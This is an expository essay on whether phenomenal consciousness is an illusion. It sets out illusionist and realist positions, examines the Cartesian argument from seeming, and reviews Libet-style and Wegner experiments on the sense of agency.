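# Whether consciousness is an illusion, and what would be left of subjective experience

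## What it means to say that consciousness is an illusion

Illusionism, in the philosophy of mind, is the view that consciousness, in one particular sense of the word, only seems to exist. The philosopher Daniel Dennett was its most prominent defender, and the philosopher Keith Frankish proposed the name. Some scientists also support it, including the neuroscientist Michael Graziano. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), the philosopher David Chalmers describes illusionists as a small minority of theorists. He rejects their view but takes it seriously. Many opponents argue, in the spirit of René Descartes, that an illusion is itself an experience, so nobody can be under the illusion of having experience.

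People also say "consciousness is an illusion" to mean quite different things, such as that we do not control our own actions or that there is no inner self. Evidence for one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others.

### Phenomenal consciousness

"Consciousness" here mainly means phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of mental life, because of which there is something it is like to see red or to be in pain. The everyday word for it is "experience."

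Phenomenal consciousness is hard to define. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016), finds that the usual methods fail. We can define a rectangle by breaking the concept into simpler ones, but phenomenal consciousness does not seem to have simpler parts. We can define a heart by what it does, but philosophers disagree about what phenomenal consciousness does, if anything. Synonyms such as "qualia" are as contentious as the term itself. Schwitzgebel therefore defines it by example, as one might teach a child the word "furniture" by pointing to things that count and things that do not.

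His positive examples include:

- sights, sounds, tastes and bodily sensations, such as a headache or the coloured shapes that appear when someone presses on closed eyes;
- deliberate mental images, such as picturing the Eiffel Tower;
- vivid emotions, such as fear after a near-accident on the road;
- thoughts and cravings that a person can clearly recall having;
- dreams.

His negative examples include:

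- the growth of fingernails and the release of growth hormone;
- knowing what six times four makes, at a time when the question has not come up;
- a standing intention to break for lunch at a certain hour;
- the processing of a picture that experimenters flash for a few milliseconds and then mask, even if it influences behaviour later.

Schwitzgebel defines phenomenal consciousness by example, as the feature most obvious to common sense that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack. He warns readers not to be clever and invent a technical feature that happens to fit.

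He also wants the definition to leave room for wonder, so its wording alone should not settle whether snails have experiences, or whether people constantly feel their feet in their shoes without attending to them. He does not build in any claim that experience is private, impossible to describe or non-physical, and he guesses that such claims are false as generalisations about all experience.

Schwitzgebel assumes that common sense supplies a single obvious concept to fit the examples, and that the examples have something important in common. To leave room for wonder, he also makes the milder assumption that the definition alone does not make it obvious how experience relates to physical processes. He thought this modest definition was enough to defend the existence of phenomenal consciousness. Replying in *Not Disillusioned* (2016), Frankish agreed that the examples share a feature and welcomed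 the definition as a neutral description of what theories of consciousness should explain. He denied only that the shared feature is a felt quality. The definition therefore works better as a common starting point than as a defence of either side.

### Access consciousness

Phenomenal consciousness is easy to confuse with what Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, called access consciousness. A mental state is access-conscious when its content is available for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Block did not require speech, because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

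One of Block's main examples is blindsight. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field. If an experimenter flashes a line there and asks them to guess whether it is vertical or horizontal, some of them guess reliably. But they do not use the information unless prompted. Block assumes that these patients lack both the visual experience and the access. It is common to infer that the function of experience is to make information usable, because patients who lack experience cannot use the information. Block objects to this inference, since the missing access explains the failure just as well.

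Block uses two cases to distinguish access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. In the first, a "superblindsight" patient has learned to prompt himself to guess what is in his blind field. The knowledge that there is an X there pops into his head, and he can reason from it and talk about it, but he says that it is not like seeing. His visual state would be access-conscious without being phenomenally conscious. In the second, someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On Block's reading, this person was phenomenally conscious of the noise all along but became access-conscious of it only at noon.

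Block offered superblindsight as a conceptual possibility and knew of no certain real case. The distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness is still disputed. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, argue that potentially phenomenal content and access are two conditions that every conscious state must meet, so a state meeting only one of them is unconscious. Ian Phillips, in *In defense of a distinction* (2026), objects that this settles by definition whether experience can occur without access, a question Block wanted evidence to settle. Both sides accept that the two concepts differ, which is all the debate about illusionism requires. Illusionists can agree that people have information available for reasoning and report while disputing the felt side of consciousness.

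### Phenomenal properties, the hard problem and zombies

Philosophers often discuss the felt side of experience in terms of phenomenal properties, or qualia (singular: quale). These are the supposed felt qualities of experiences, such as the hurtfulness of a pain. We are supposed to know them by introspection, the processes by which we form representations of, and judgements about, our own mental states, as when we notice that a headache has eased. Some philosophers add that phenomenal properties are simple, private and known without any possibility of error. The more of these claims a definition includes, the easier it is to deny that anything has such properties.

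Phenomenal properties are the source of what Chalmers named the hard problem of explaining why and how physical processes in the brain give rise to experience. He contrasts it with the "easy" problems of explaining functions such as learning, memory and verbal report. These may take a great deal of work, but researchers know that solving one means finding the mechanism that performs the function. Chalmers argues that solving all of them would still leave open why experience accompanies these functions.

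A philosophical zombie is an imagined physical duplicate of a person that has no phenomenal consciousness. It would wince when hurt and insist that it was in pain, but it would feel nothing. Philosophers ask whether this idea is coherent and, if it is, whether physical facts alone can account for experience. In a survey of professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 36% thought zombies conceivable but not possible, 56% held that the mind is physical, and 27% held that it is not.

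### What makes something an illusion

An illusion is a systematic misrepresentation, in which things reliably appear other than they are under certain conditions. A standard example is the Müller-Lyer figure, which *The Müller-Lyer illusion and the Cultural Byproduct Hypothesis* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) describes as two lines of equal length with arrowheads that point inward or outward. One line looks longer than the other, even after the viewer has measured both and knows they are equal. One explanation, given by the online catalogue the Illusions Index, is that the relevant parts of the visual system work semi-independently of the rest of the mind, so they go on producing the appearance whatever the viewer knows.

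People can drop an ordinary mistake once they learn better, but an illusion can persist. For example, two equal lines can still look unequal after someone measures them. Similarly, Frankish does not predict that someone who accepts illusionism will stop finding that pains seem to have a felt quality. An opponent therefore cannot refute him just by looking inward and reporting that the felt quality still seems to be there. That report does not support him either, because a real felt quality would also still seem to be there.

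Someone who calls consciousness an illusion might mean that it exists but we misdescribe it, in the way that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are real but only seem to differ in length. Or they might mean that there is no such thing as consciousness, just as there is no water when a traveller hallucinates an oasis.

### Four claims that share a slogan

Some people who say that consciousness is an illusion mean that our sense of agency is an illusion. We have the impression that we control our actions, choices and thoughts, but they claim that these do not come from us in the way they seem to. If they are right, a person who reaches for a cup still feels the cup and still has the impression of having chosen to reach. Philosophers react very differently to this claim and to the denial of experience. In *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, Takuya Niikawa (2021)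 points out that even defenders of free will do not seem to find its denial ridiculous, whereas many philosophers call the denial of phenomenal consciousness ridiculous. He suggests that the contrast may reflect a real difference between the concepts of free will and phenomenal consciousness.

Another claim concerns the self. Immanuel Kant attributed our intuition that the self is a simple substance to an illusion. In *Delusions of consciousness*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore (2016) argues that the brain has no place for an inner observer and no work for one to do, only many processes running in parallel. On her account, the brain briefly ties some of these processes to a model of a watching self when we ask ourselves whether we are conscious. If she is right, no single, lasting self stands behind a person's experiences and receives them. Blackmore locates the error in the theories we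 build on sensations such as the feel of cold fingers or the sound of birdsong, not in the sensations themselves, and for that reason prefers to speak of delusions.

Blackmore also argues that experience is less rich and less continuous than we suppose. While climbing a hill, she asked herself what she had been conscious of a moment before, and only then remembered that she had looked at her watch two steps earlier. She thinks nothing could settle whether she had checked the time consciously. Whenever we ask whether we are conscious now, the answer is yes, and we wrongly infer that it would have been yes all along. Similarly, we find detail wherever we look and so assume that we have the whole scene in mind at once. Experiments on change blindness, in which people miss large changes to a picture, support this point. If she is right, we do not have an unbroken stream of experience that presents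 our surroundings in full detail.

In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), Frankish distinguishes his view from this idea, which is called the "grand illusion" in the case of vision. The idea concerns how much experience we have, while his view concerns what experience is, so someone could believe that vision is as detailed as it seems and still be an illusionist. He does take some support from the experiments, because they show that people can be badly wrong about their own experience.

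His own claim is that phenomenal properties do not exist. If that is true, no pain has ever had a felt hurtfulness, physical or otherwise. People would still detect injuries, try to avoid them and sincerely say that they hurt. They would be wrong only about the felt quality they think they are reporting. They could still control their actions, since a decision could cause an action without having any felt quality.

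Only the claim that phenomenal properties do not exist directly contradicts the Cartesian reply. A person could lack control and an inner self, take in very little of a scene, and still feel a toothache.

### The positions and what divides them

Phenomenal realists hold that phenomenal properties exist. Some, including dualists (who hold that the mind is not wholly physical), think that explaining these properties will take more than present-day science. Others expect to explain them in physical terms. Many of these physicalists are also weak illusionists, who accept that phenomenal properties exist but think that introspection misleads us about some of their features, for example by making them seem private or indescribable. Strong illusionists hold that phenomenal properties do not exist, and "illusionism" without a qualifier usually means their view.

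The mild end of this range is not very controversial. Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, argues that the brain's internal models are never fully accurate, so that any workable theory of consciousness will almost certainly contain some element of illusion. A realist can agree. The strong version is another matter, and the argument over it turns largely on the following questions:

- Could experience seem to exist without existing? Lines can look unequal and be equal, but many realists hold that no such gap between seeming and being can open up in the case of experience.
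- How far should we trust introspection when it conflicts with what scientific theory would lead us to expect?
- Can illusionists explain how a brain produces the impression of felt qualities? Frankish calls this the illusion problem, and admitted in 2016 that illusionists had only vague sketches of an answer.
- If no pain has a felt hurtfulness, what is bad about being in pain?

Niikawa doubts that illusionists and their opponents are discussing the same thing. He argues that illusionists use "phenomenal consciousness" in a sense that allows reasonable doubt about whether it exists, that their opponents use it in a sense that does not, and that there is no single sense on which they disagree. Schwitzgebel's examples give some reason to question this. Frankish and Schwitzgebel accept the same list of cases and agree that the cases have something in common, but they disagree about whether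 the common feature is a felt quality or a physical one that introspection misrepresents as felt. That does not look like a purely verbal disagreement. Niikawa could reply that "felt" is as ambiguous as the term it is meant to explain.

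## The Cartesian argument that experience cannot be doubted

René Descartes set out the reasoning behind the Cartesian reply in the second part of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). He looked for one thing that was certain by treating a belief as false if he could find the slightest reason to doubt it. His main conclusion was that he existed. Modern defenders of experience use much the same reasoning to conclude that experience exists.

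### The deceiver and "I am, I exist"

By the start of the Second Meditation, Descartes has stopped trusting his senses, partly because a dream could produce the same experiences. Dreaming gives him no reason to doubt arithmetic, since two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep. So he imagines an enormously powerful and cunning deceiver who does everything possible to mislead him, perhaps even about simple sums.

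The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* points out that Descartes thought a weak maker would give him just as much reason for doubt as a powerful deceiver, because a weak maker would be more likely to have given him a defective mind. His underlying worry is that, for all he knows, human minds get things wrong even when they feel sure. Illusionists raise a narrower doubt of the same kind, about whether introspection gets our own experiences right.

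Descartes then supposes that he has no senses and no body, and that there is no earth or sky. He asks whether it follows that he does not exist either, and answers that it does not, because he must exist to be persuaded of anything or to be deceived. He concludes that "I am, I exist" is true whenever he says or thinks it. Philosophers call this argument the cogito, after the Latin for "I think, therefore I am," although that sentence does not appear in the *Meditations*.

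"I am thinking" is safer from doubt than "two and three make five", although both are as obvious as anything could be. A deceiver who tried to make Descartes wrong about whether he was thinking would have to give him a thought, and Descartes would then be right that he was thinking.

This certainty covers only the thinker's own present thought. Descartes cannot use his memory of thinking last Tuesday to prove that he existed then, since the memory may be false. Scholars disagree about whether he meant the cogito as an inference from "I think" to "I exist" or as something he simply sees to be true. Some also doubt that he counted it as perfect knowledge before he had proved that God exists. On all these readings, the cogito's special security comes from the act of thinking.

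### "I seem to see light"

Descartes next asks what he is. He used to believe that he had a face and hands, and that he ate, walked and perceived things. All of these seem to require a body, which he is supposing he does not have. Thinking is the only one of his old attributes that he cannot set aside, so he calls himself a thinking thing.

He then says that a thinking thing doubts, understands, affirms, denies and wills, and also imagines and perceives. Perceiving is surprising here, because he has just excluded it on the grounds that it requires a body. He says that he sees light, hears a noise and feels heat, though someone may object that he is only dreaming. He accepts the objection but replies that it is still certain that he seems to see, hear and feel these things, and that "this cannot be false." He concludes that perceiving, in this strict sense, is a kind of thinking.

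Descartes distinguishes two things that the word "seeing" usually covers: physical sight, which requires eyes and light, and seeming to see, which happens in dreams too. His term "thought" therefore includes sensing and seeming as well as reasoning. "I am walking, so I exist" does not work as a version of the cogito, because he may have no legs, but "it seems to me that I am walking, so I exist" does.

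The passage extends Descartes's certainty from thinking in general to particular seemings, and this extension is less secure than the cogito. If a deceiver made a woman believe falsely that she seemed to see light, she would have a thought, the false belief, but not the seeming. Descartes rules this out by saying that the seeming is certain. He does not show that doubting a seeming would produce one, whereas doubting one's thinking does produce a thought.

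### The argument in steps

Put in modern terms, and aimed at experience instead of the self, the argument runs as follows:

1. A deceiver may be misleading me about everything I believe about the world and my own body.
2. If so, things seem to me a certain way, although they are not that way.
3. If not, things still seem to me a certain way, and they are that way.
4. So, whether or not anyone is misleading me, things seem to me a certain way.
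5. **A seeming is itself an experience.**
6. So experience exists.

Step 1 describes the worst case, but the conclusion does not depend on how likely that case is, because steps 2 and 3 cover both possibilities. Illusionists accept step 4, since they agree that phenomenal properties seem to exist, but they disagree with realists about step 5.

Even if step 5 is true, the conclusion leaves open whether experience belongs to a lasting self, whether people control their thoughts, and what experience consists of. Two eighteenth-century critics help show how little it establishes.

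### Lichtenberg and the missing thinker

The German physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg accepted that we know our sensations and thoughts exist, but he thought the "I" in "I am thinking" claimed more than that. He suggested saying "it is thinking" the way we say "it is lightning." In that sentence, "it" doesn't name anything that produces the flash and is there only because the sentence needs a subject.

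Readers often take Lichtenberg to be asking whether a thought needs an owner, but he was also interested in whether we produce our thoughts. He noted that some thoughts do not depend on us, while we at least believe that others do, and he asked where the boundary lies. A woman may have a tune running through her head while she works out a sum. Both belong to her, but she seems to produce only the calculation. The cogito does not show that she produces either.

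Bertrand Russell later questioned Descartes's assumption that thoughts belong to an "I." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Russell thought Descartes should have started from "there are thoughts." On this view, Descartes may say "there is pain" but not "I am in pain."

One reply is that introspection reveals more than Russell allows. A pain appears as mine, from a point of view, and "I" may just express this feature of the experience. The reply fits Descartes's text, because immediately after concluding that he exists, he says that he does not yet know clearly what he is. But it only adds a point of view to the pain, which Russell never denied occurs. It does not restore an author of thoughts or a self behind them. The six steps also survive Lichtenberg's objection, because step 5 leads to the same conclusion if "there is a seeming" replaces "things seem to me a certain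 way."

### Hume's search for a self

David Hume, in *Of personal identity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), rejected the claim that we are directly aware of a self that stays the same throughout life. He held that every genuine idea derives from an impression, a vivid perception such as a sensation or an emotion. The idea of a lasting self would therefore have to derive from an impression that lasted a whole life. No impression lasts that long, since feelings such as pain, pleasure, grief and joy replace one another.

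When Hume looked inward, he always came upon some particular perception, such as heat, cold, love or hatred. He wrote, "I never can catch myself at any time without a perception," and concluded that a person is a bundle of constantly changing perceptions. He thought we believe in something more because our perceptions resemble and cause one another, so the imagination moves easily from one to the next and mistakes the series for a single thing. Similarly, when a noise stops and starts again, we say it is the same noise.

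Hume's argument is weaker against the existence of a self than against our awareness of one. He allowed that another person might find something simple and continuous within, though he was certain that he had no such thing himself. His argument also relies on the premise that ideas derive from impressions, which Descartes would have rejected because he thought some ideas are innate. But Hume's search casts no doubt on perceptions, since he could report that he kept missing the self only because he kept finding perceptions, such as those of heat and cold.

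Hume did not claim to know what perceptions are made of. He compared the mind to a theatre in which perceptions come and go, but warned against taking the comparison too far, because we have no notion of where the scenes take place or what the theatre is made of. Descartes was just as cautious at this stage, saying that he could not determine whether the body whose existence he doubted was the same thing as himself. He came to believe that mind and body are distinct, but the cogito does not establish this. A person could be certain of being in pain and have no idea whether pain is a process in the brain.

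### Two modern statements

The philosopher Galen Strawson gives a modern version of the argument in *The Consciousness Deniers* (2018), an essay for The New York Review of Books. He calls the denial of conscious experience the silliest claim anyone has ever made. In his view, an illusion of experience is itself an experience. He asks readers to suppose they have been hypnotised to feel intense pain. An observer might call the pain illusory because there is no injury, but Strawson answers that "to seem to feel pain is to be in pain."

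Strawson (2019), in *A hundred years of consciousness*, imagines that a hypnotist has made you believe you have been shot in the stomach, and you are doubled up on the ground. He argues that other people have a moral reason to end the hypnosis, because your experience is real and awful. The example shows that a pain can be real when there is no wound. Illusionists can accept this, since they do not identify pain with injury, and they can agree that the victim is in a terrible state and needs help. But they would say that introspection misrepresents this state as having a felt quality, and the example does not rule that out.

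Strawson also claims that we are directly acquainted with experience just by having it, or as he puts it, "the having is the knowing." He thinks we can have an experience without knowing everything about it, because experiences are neural processes and we are not aware of their neural features when we have them. On this point he disagrees with Descartes's settled view, although he is just as confident that experience exists.

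Strawson argues that materialists who deny experience have kept one of Descartes's mistakes. They reason that everything that exists is natural, that everything natural is physical, and that experience cannot be physical, so experience does not exist. Strawson accepts the first two premises but rejects the third. In his view, physics describes quantities and structure but not the ultimate nature of whatever has that structure, so we do not know enough about matter to say that it could not be experience. If he is right, a thorough materialist need not deny experience.

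Sam Harris, an American writer with a background in neuroscience, reaches the same conclusion by a similar argument in *The Mystery of Consciousness* (2011). In place of the deceiver, he imagines that he is a brain in a vat, with false memories and perceptions of a world that does not exist. Even then, it would be indisputable, at least to him, that he was having an experience. He concludes that consciousness, in the phenomenal sense, is "the one thing" that could not turn out to be illusory.

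Harris does not extend this certainty to the self or to free will. Sean Fargo's summary of one of Harris's talks (2015) reports his view that the self is an illusion, if "self" means a thinker in addition to the thoughts. *Will This Post Make Sam Harris Change His Mind About Free Will?*, a column in Scientific American, criticizes him for holding that free will is an illusion too. These views are consistent with his view of consciousness, because he counts any seeming as consciousness, including the illusion of being the author of one's choices.

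He also accepts that we may be wrong about much concerning consciousness itself: how it arises, how it relates to matter, and exactly what we are conscious of at a given time. He says that the certainty of experience does not rule out its being identical to certain brain processes, although he cannot make sense of the idea that unconscious events produce it. He concedes that disagreements at this level often come down to irreconcilable intuitions.

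Derakhshani challenges Harris's phrase "the one thing" in *Another thing in this universe that cannot be an illusion* (2023), arguing that reason cannot be an illusion either, because anyone who argues that the rules of logic might be an illusion has to use those rules. He sees a parallel with consciousness, which he thinks people presuppose when they try to explain it away. The parallel is incomplete, because nobody can argue without drawing inferences, whereas illusionists deny that arguing requires felt experience. A zombie, if the idea makes sense, would produce the same arguments without feeling anything.

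### Getting from a seeming to a felt experience

Whether step 5 is true depends on what "seeming" means. Sometimes people use the word to report a judgement. Someone who says "It seems that the shop is closed" usually means that she is inclined to believe the shop is closed, and she need not have any special feeling.

Something can seem true to a person without her making a judgement of this kind. The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal, perhaps because her visual system continues to represent them as unequal. Such representations may not require experience. On the usual interpretation of blindsight, for example, a patient's brain carries information about the direction of a line that he does not consciously see.

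Realists use "seeming" to mean a felt appearance, such as the way red looks or the way a burn feels. If the word means this, step 5 is trivially true, but steps 2 and 3 already assume that there is experience. If it means a judgement or a representation, steps 2 and 3 avoid that assumption, but step 5 needs an argument. The six steps are most persuasive to a reader who takes "seeming" to mean a judgement or representation in steps 2 and 3 and a felt appearance in step 5.

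Descartes's text does not resolve the ambiguity. When he applies his argument to a piece of wax, he treats "I see" and "I think I see" as equivalent. The difference does not matter for his purpose, because a judgement is enough to prove that a thinker exists, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to prove that there are felt qualities.

Daniel Dennett used this gap in a 2018 letter responding to Strawson's essay. He said that he denied consciousness only in the sense that Strawson insists upon. In his view, people who reflect on their minds mistakenly theorize that they are directly acquainted with special properties. He compared Strawson to a cancer patient who thinks that having the disease reveals its essential nature. The patient knows how the cancer seems to him, but that is no substitute for research.

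In his reply to the letter, Strawson quoted an earlier and blunter statement in which Dennett said that there are no "real seemings." Dennett thought that judgements are about the qualities of experience in the way novels are about their characters. Rabbit Angstrom, the hero of John Updike's novels, seems like a real person, but there is no such man. If Dennett is right, someone can judge that she has a felt pain although no felt quality exists, and the judgement need not be felt either.

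Derakhshani offers a further argument for step 5. If illusionists say that the seeming is also an illusion, then it only seems to seem that there is experience, and the same question comes up again without end. This would be a serious problem for someone who explained each seeming by another seeming, but Dennett can say that the seeming is a judgement in the brain, which is a real event, so no second illusion is needed.

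In *The Illusion of Illusionism* (2024), the physician and philosopher Raymond Tallis argues that a person can be wrong about whether there is a pink elephant in front of him, but not about whether he is having an experience of seeing one. He also argues that even a representation requires experience, because nothing can be misrepresented unless it is presented to a conscious subject. The reflection of a cloud in a puddle, he says, represents the cloud only when someone conscious looks at it.

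Blindsight suggests that, contrary to Tallis, illusionists can appeal to misrepresentation without admitting experience. The patient's brain seems to represent the line, and could get its direction wrong, without any experience of it. Tallis could answer that this is "representation" only in a loose sense whose meaning depends on conscious observers, but he would then be relying on a theory of representation that illusionists reject.

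Strawson accepts that his argument begs the question. He agrees with the philosopher Georges Rey that nobody can defend experience against someone who denies it without assuming that it exists. He compares the denial to a theory that consciousness is just pizza. We would rightly reject that theory because we know what consciousness is like, even though its supporters could complain that we had assumed our conclusion.

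He is right that an argument can beg the question and still have true premises. But the pizza theory doesn't explain why we are so sure that it is false. Illusionists do try to explain why we are sure that we have felt experiences, and their explanations, even if incomplete, give us some reason to examine that certainty.

A realist who wants to do more than repeat that experience is certain needs a separate argument for step 5. One option is to defend John Searle's thesis that, in consciousness, there is no gap between how things seem and how they are. Another is to argue, as Chalmers does, that our acquaintance with our own pains does not depend on judgement.

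## Experiments suggesting that our sense of agency misleads us

Descartes's argument leaves open whether people produce their own thoughts and actions. It seems to us that we do. Since the 1970s, psychologists and neuroscientists have collected cases in which this sense of agency appears to mislead people about when they decided, whether they acted at all, or why they chose as they did.

### Libet's clock

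Before someone makes a movement that nothing outside has prompted, the voltage over the top of the scalp drifts negative, sometimes for a second or more. Researchers call this drift the readiness potential. The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet wanted to know whether it begins before or after people become aware of wanting to move.

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, recruited six students, but the recordings from one were too poor to use, leaving five. Each student watched a spot of light circle a dial every 2.56 seconds. After the spot had gone round once, the student flicked the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever he or she felt like it, trying to let the urge come without planning. The student then reported where the spot had been when he or she first wanted to move. Electrodes recorded brain activity and the start of muscle activity,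 and a computer averaged the brain recordings over 40 movements, because the readiness potential before a single movement is hard to see.

When the students described all 40 movements as spontaneous, the readiness potential began on average about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge, and always at least about 150 milliseconds before it. The urge came about 200 milliseconds before the movement. When they had planned some of the movements in advance, the potential began even earlier, about 800 milliseconds before the urge. Libet concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act unconsciously. He thought that the 200 milliseconds between urge and movement left a person time to stop the act consciously.

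Libet told the students that no answer about the urge could be wrong, and asked whether any movement had happened without a prior urge. Three of the five said that a few movements had surprised them in this way. To measure how accurately the students read the dial, he gave them weak pulses on the hand at unpredictable times and asked when they had felt them.

### Doubts about timing an urge

A report about an urge is much harder to check than a report about a pulse on the hand, because nobody else can observe when the urge began. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias (2002) adds in *When consciousness matters* that people may not agree on what they are timing. When he asked people to lift a finger spontaneously, some felt themselves start the movement, others felt an urge come over them, and others noticed a desire to move only afterwards.

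In some of Libet's sessions, students reported when they became aware of actually moving, and on average they chose a moment less than a tenth of a second before the muscle became active. They may have been timing the brain's command to move, or they may have misread the dial. An error that small would not explain the 350 milliseconds between the start of the brain activity and the reported intention to move, but it suggests that the reports are imprecise.

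*A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) pooled later studies and found largely the same order of events as Libet. However, Libet's conclusion depends on the interval between the start of the brain activity and the reported intention. Only six studies had measured that interval, and the estimate for it was very uncertain.

In some experiments, the order of the tasks changed the results. Participants who first practised reporting when they moved, and only later reported when they intended to move, placed the intention before the movement, as Libet's students did. Participants who reported their intentions first placed the two at about the same time. This is a more serious problem than misreading the dial, because it suggests that people may infer when they must have felt the urge, partly from what the experimenters have already asked them.

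The start of the readiness potential is also hard to determine. In a replication described in *Lost in time* (2015), one method of calculating it placed one participant's intention before the brain activity.

### Is the readiness potential a decision?

Libet assumed that the start of the readiness potential shows the brain beginning to act. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, offered a different explanation. They modelled the decision about when to move as a quantity, x, that drifts up and down until it reaches a threshold and triggers the movement. In each small step of time dt, it changes by:

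dx = (I − kx) dt + cξ√dt

Here I is a weak, constant push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to move at some point. The term kx is a leak that pulls x down more strongly the higher it gets, and ξ is random noise, scaled by c. With I at 0.11 and k at 0.5, the push and the leak balance when x is 0.22. The threshold is 0.298, so the push alone would never produce a movement. The person moves when noise raises x to the threshold.

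This explains the slow build-up without an early decision. Researchers align their recordings at the moment of movement and average backwards, so they select only the stretches of noise that ended at the threshold. Similarly, if someone averaged a river's level over the hours before each of its floods, the average would rise smoothly, but that would not mean each flood had already begun when the rise started.

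Schurger and colleagues tested the model in a second experiment by sometimes interrupting participants with a sound, their cue to press a button at once. If the model is right, people should respond fastest when x is already high. The fastest responses did follow a slow negative drift that began well before the sound, although participants could not have known the sound was coming.

If this explanation is correct, the brain commits to moving much later than Libet thought, perhaps close to the time of the reported urge. But in the model, noise largely determines the exact moment, so conscious choice does not control the timing. This may be unsurprising in an experiment that asks people not to plan.

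There is also evidence that noise is not the full explanation. *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) compared trials in which people chose to skip a dull waiting period with trials in which they were told to skip it. Brain recordings varied less from trial to trial as an action approached, and this variation fell more before self-chosen actions. This would be expected if people consistently prepare such actions.

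### Asking before the movement

Some researchers have replaced the clock with a tone that sounds at a random time, before the person has moved. The experimenters then ask whether the person was about to move. The person has not yet acted, so the answer cannot be a story made up to fit a completed action.

Two recent studies of this kind disagree about whether the readiness potential is linked to awareness of preparing to move. *Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) asked 24 students to press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds, but to hold still if they heard a tone. Among the 20 students with a visible readiness potential, brain recordings before the tone were no different when students said they had been preparing to move than when they said they had not, and the data favoured "no difference" by about eleven to one. A readiness potential did appear before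 the tone when students failed to stop themselves. When the researchers counted these failures as reported preparation, they found the same link between awareness and the potential as the earlier study.

In their best-fitting model, the answer to "Were you preparing to move?" depends on whether brain activity rises or falls just after the tone. People may therefore base their reports of what they were doing before the tone partly on brain activity after it.

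Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, used a more purposeful task than Libet's. They gave 51 people a minute to type as many words as possible from a category such as animals, and sometimes interrupted them between words to ask whether they were about to type the next one. People became more likely to say yes as the expected start of the next word approached. Yes and no answers were equally likely about 1.1 seconds before the expected start in one experiment and 1.3 seconds before it in the other, much earlier than the urges Libet recorded. A signal like the readiness potential was stronger before the interruptions at which people said yes. Huang and colleagues conclude that we do not simply invent our intentions after acting.

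Their result also has weaknesses. The interrupted word was never typed on schedule, so the researchers had to estimate from the person's earlier pace when it would have begun. Someone about to type a word has also just remembered it, so the signal may partly reflect the search for the word. It is unclear whether the two studies disagree because of the task or because of how they handled people who could not stop in time.

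Even if Libet was right about the order of events, his conclusion covers only the last moments before a movement. Zhu (2004), in *Is conscious will an illusion?*, points out that the students had already consciously agreed to flick their wrists, and that this intention guided what they did afterwards. The brain may have begun each flick before the student felt an urge, but it would not have done so if the student had refused to take part.

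### Wegner's theory of authorship

The psychologist Daniel Wegner asked a broader question: how do we come to feel that we did something? Wegner, in *The mind’s best trick* (2003), argues that we do not perceive our thoughts causing our actions. We infer it, much as we infer that one billiard ball has moved another. He thinks we feel that we willed an action when three conditions hold:

- priority: a thought about the action comes just before it;
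- consistency: the thought fits the action;
- exclusivity: we notice no other likely cause.

Someone who thinks about turning on a light, presses the switch and sees the light come on will feel that she did it. She would feel this less strongly if she saw another person's hand on a second switch. Her feeling rests on an inference that can be wrong, since the thought and the action may match only because an unconscious process caused both.

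During the table-turning craze of the 1850s, people moved tables without feeling that they were doing it. Groups sat with their hands on a light table and waited. Often, after a long time, the table rocked or even circled the room, and the sitters credited spirits. In 1853 the physicist Michael Faraday put force-measuring devices between the sitters' hands and the table and found that the sitters were pushing it. On Wegner's theory, they didn't feel they were pushing because they had no thought of pushing that matched the table's movement and had another cause, spirits, in mind.

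Wegner and Thalia Wheatley looked for the opposite error in their "I Spy" experiment of 1999. A participant shared a computer mouse with another person, who was secretly working for the experimenters. Together they moved a cursor over pictures of objects while the participant heard words through headphones. On some trials the participant heard the word "swan" and the accomplice gently forced the cursor to stop on the swan. Participants rated how much they had intended the stop. They gave higher ratings if they had heard the word one or five seconds before the stop, but not if they had heard it 30 seconds before or one second after. On other trials the accomplice did not force the stop, and hearing the word had no effect on where the cursor went, so it is unlikely that the word led participants to steer towards the swan.

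Wegner also cites an experiment in which people chose which index finger to move whenever they heard a click. Researchers applied magnetic pulses over the motor cortex, which strongly influenced the choice when people responded quickly. The participants still said they had willed the movement.

### From "sometimes wrong" to "never the cause"

In *Agency, authorship, and illusion* (2005), Nahmias accepts that Wegner's three conditions affect how much agency people feel, but doubts that the experiments created full illusions of it. He notes that hearing the right word in "I Spy" raised the average rating of intention only from about 45% to about 60%. In another of Wegner's experiments, participants looked in a mirror and saw someone else's arms where their own should have been. Hearing instructions that matched the movements raised their sense of control by about one point on a seven-point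 scale, but the average stayed below three, so they still did not regard the movements as their own.

Nahmias's main objection would apply even if the effects were larger. A hologram can give someone the experience of seeing an orange, but it does not follow that oranges never cause such experiences. Similarly, people sometimes intend an action that something else causes, and sometimes act without intending to, but intentions may still ordinarily cause actions. To show that they never do, researchers would need evidence that the brain processes that form our intentions do not influence those that produce our behaviour. Wegner's examples do not provide this evidence, because each has a special explanation, such as an accomplice holding the mouse.

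Zhu makes a similar objection to Wegner's use of automatic behaviour. Psychologists have found that much of mental life happens without conscious guidance, and Wegner suggests that automatic behaviour may be the rule and conscious control the exception. Zhu replies that typing and driving are also largely automatic, yet people do them on purpose and can stop. Conscious control might account for a small share of what we do and still matter a great deal when we plan, correct mistakes or resist temptation.

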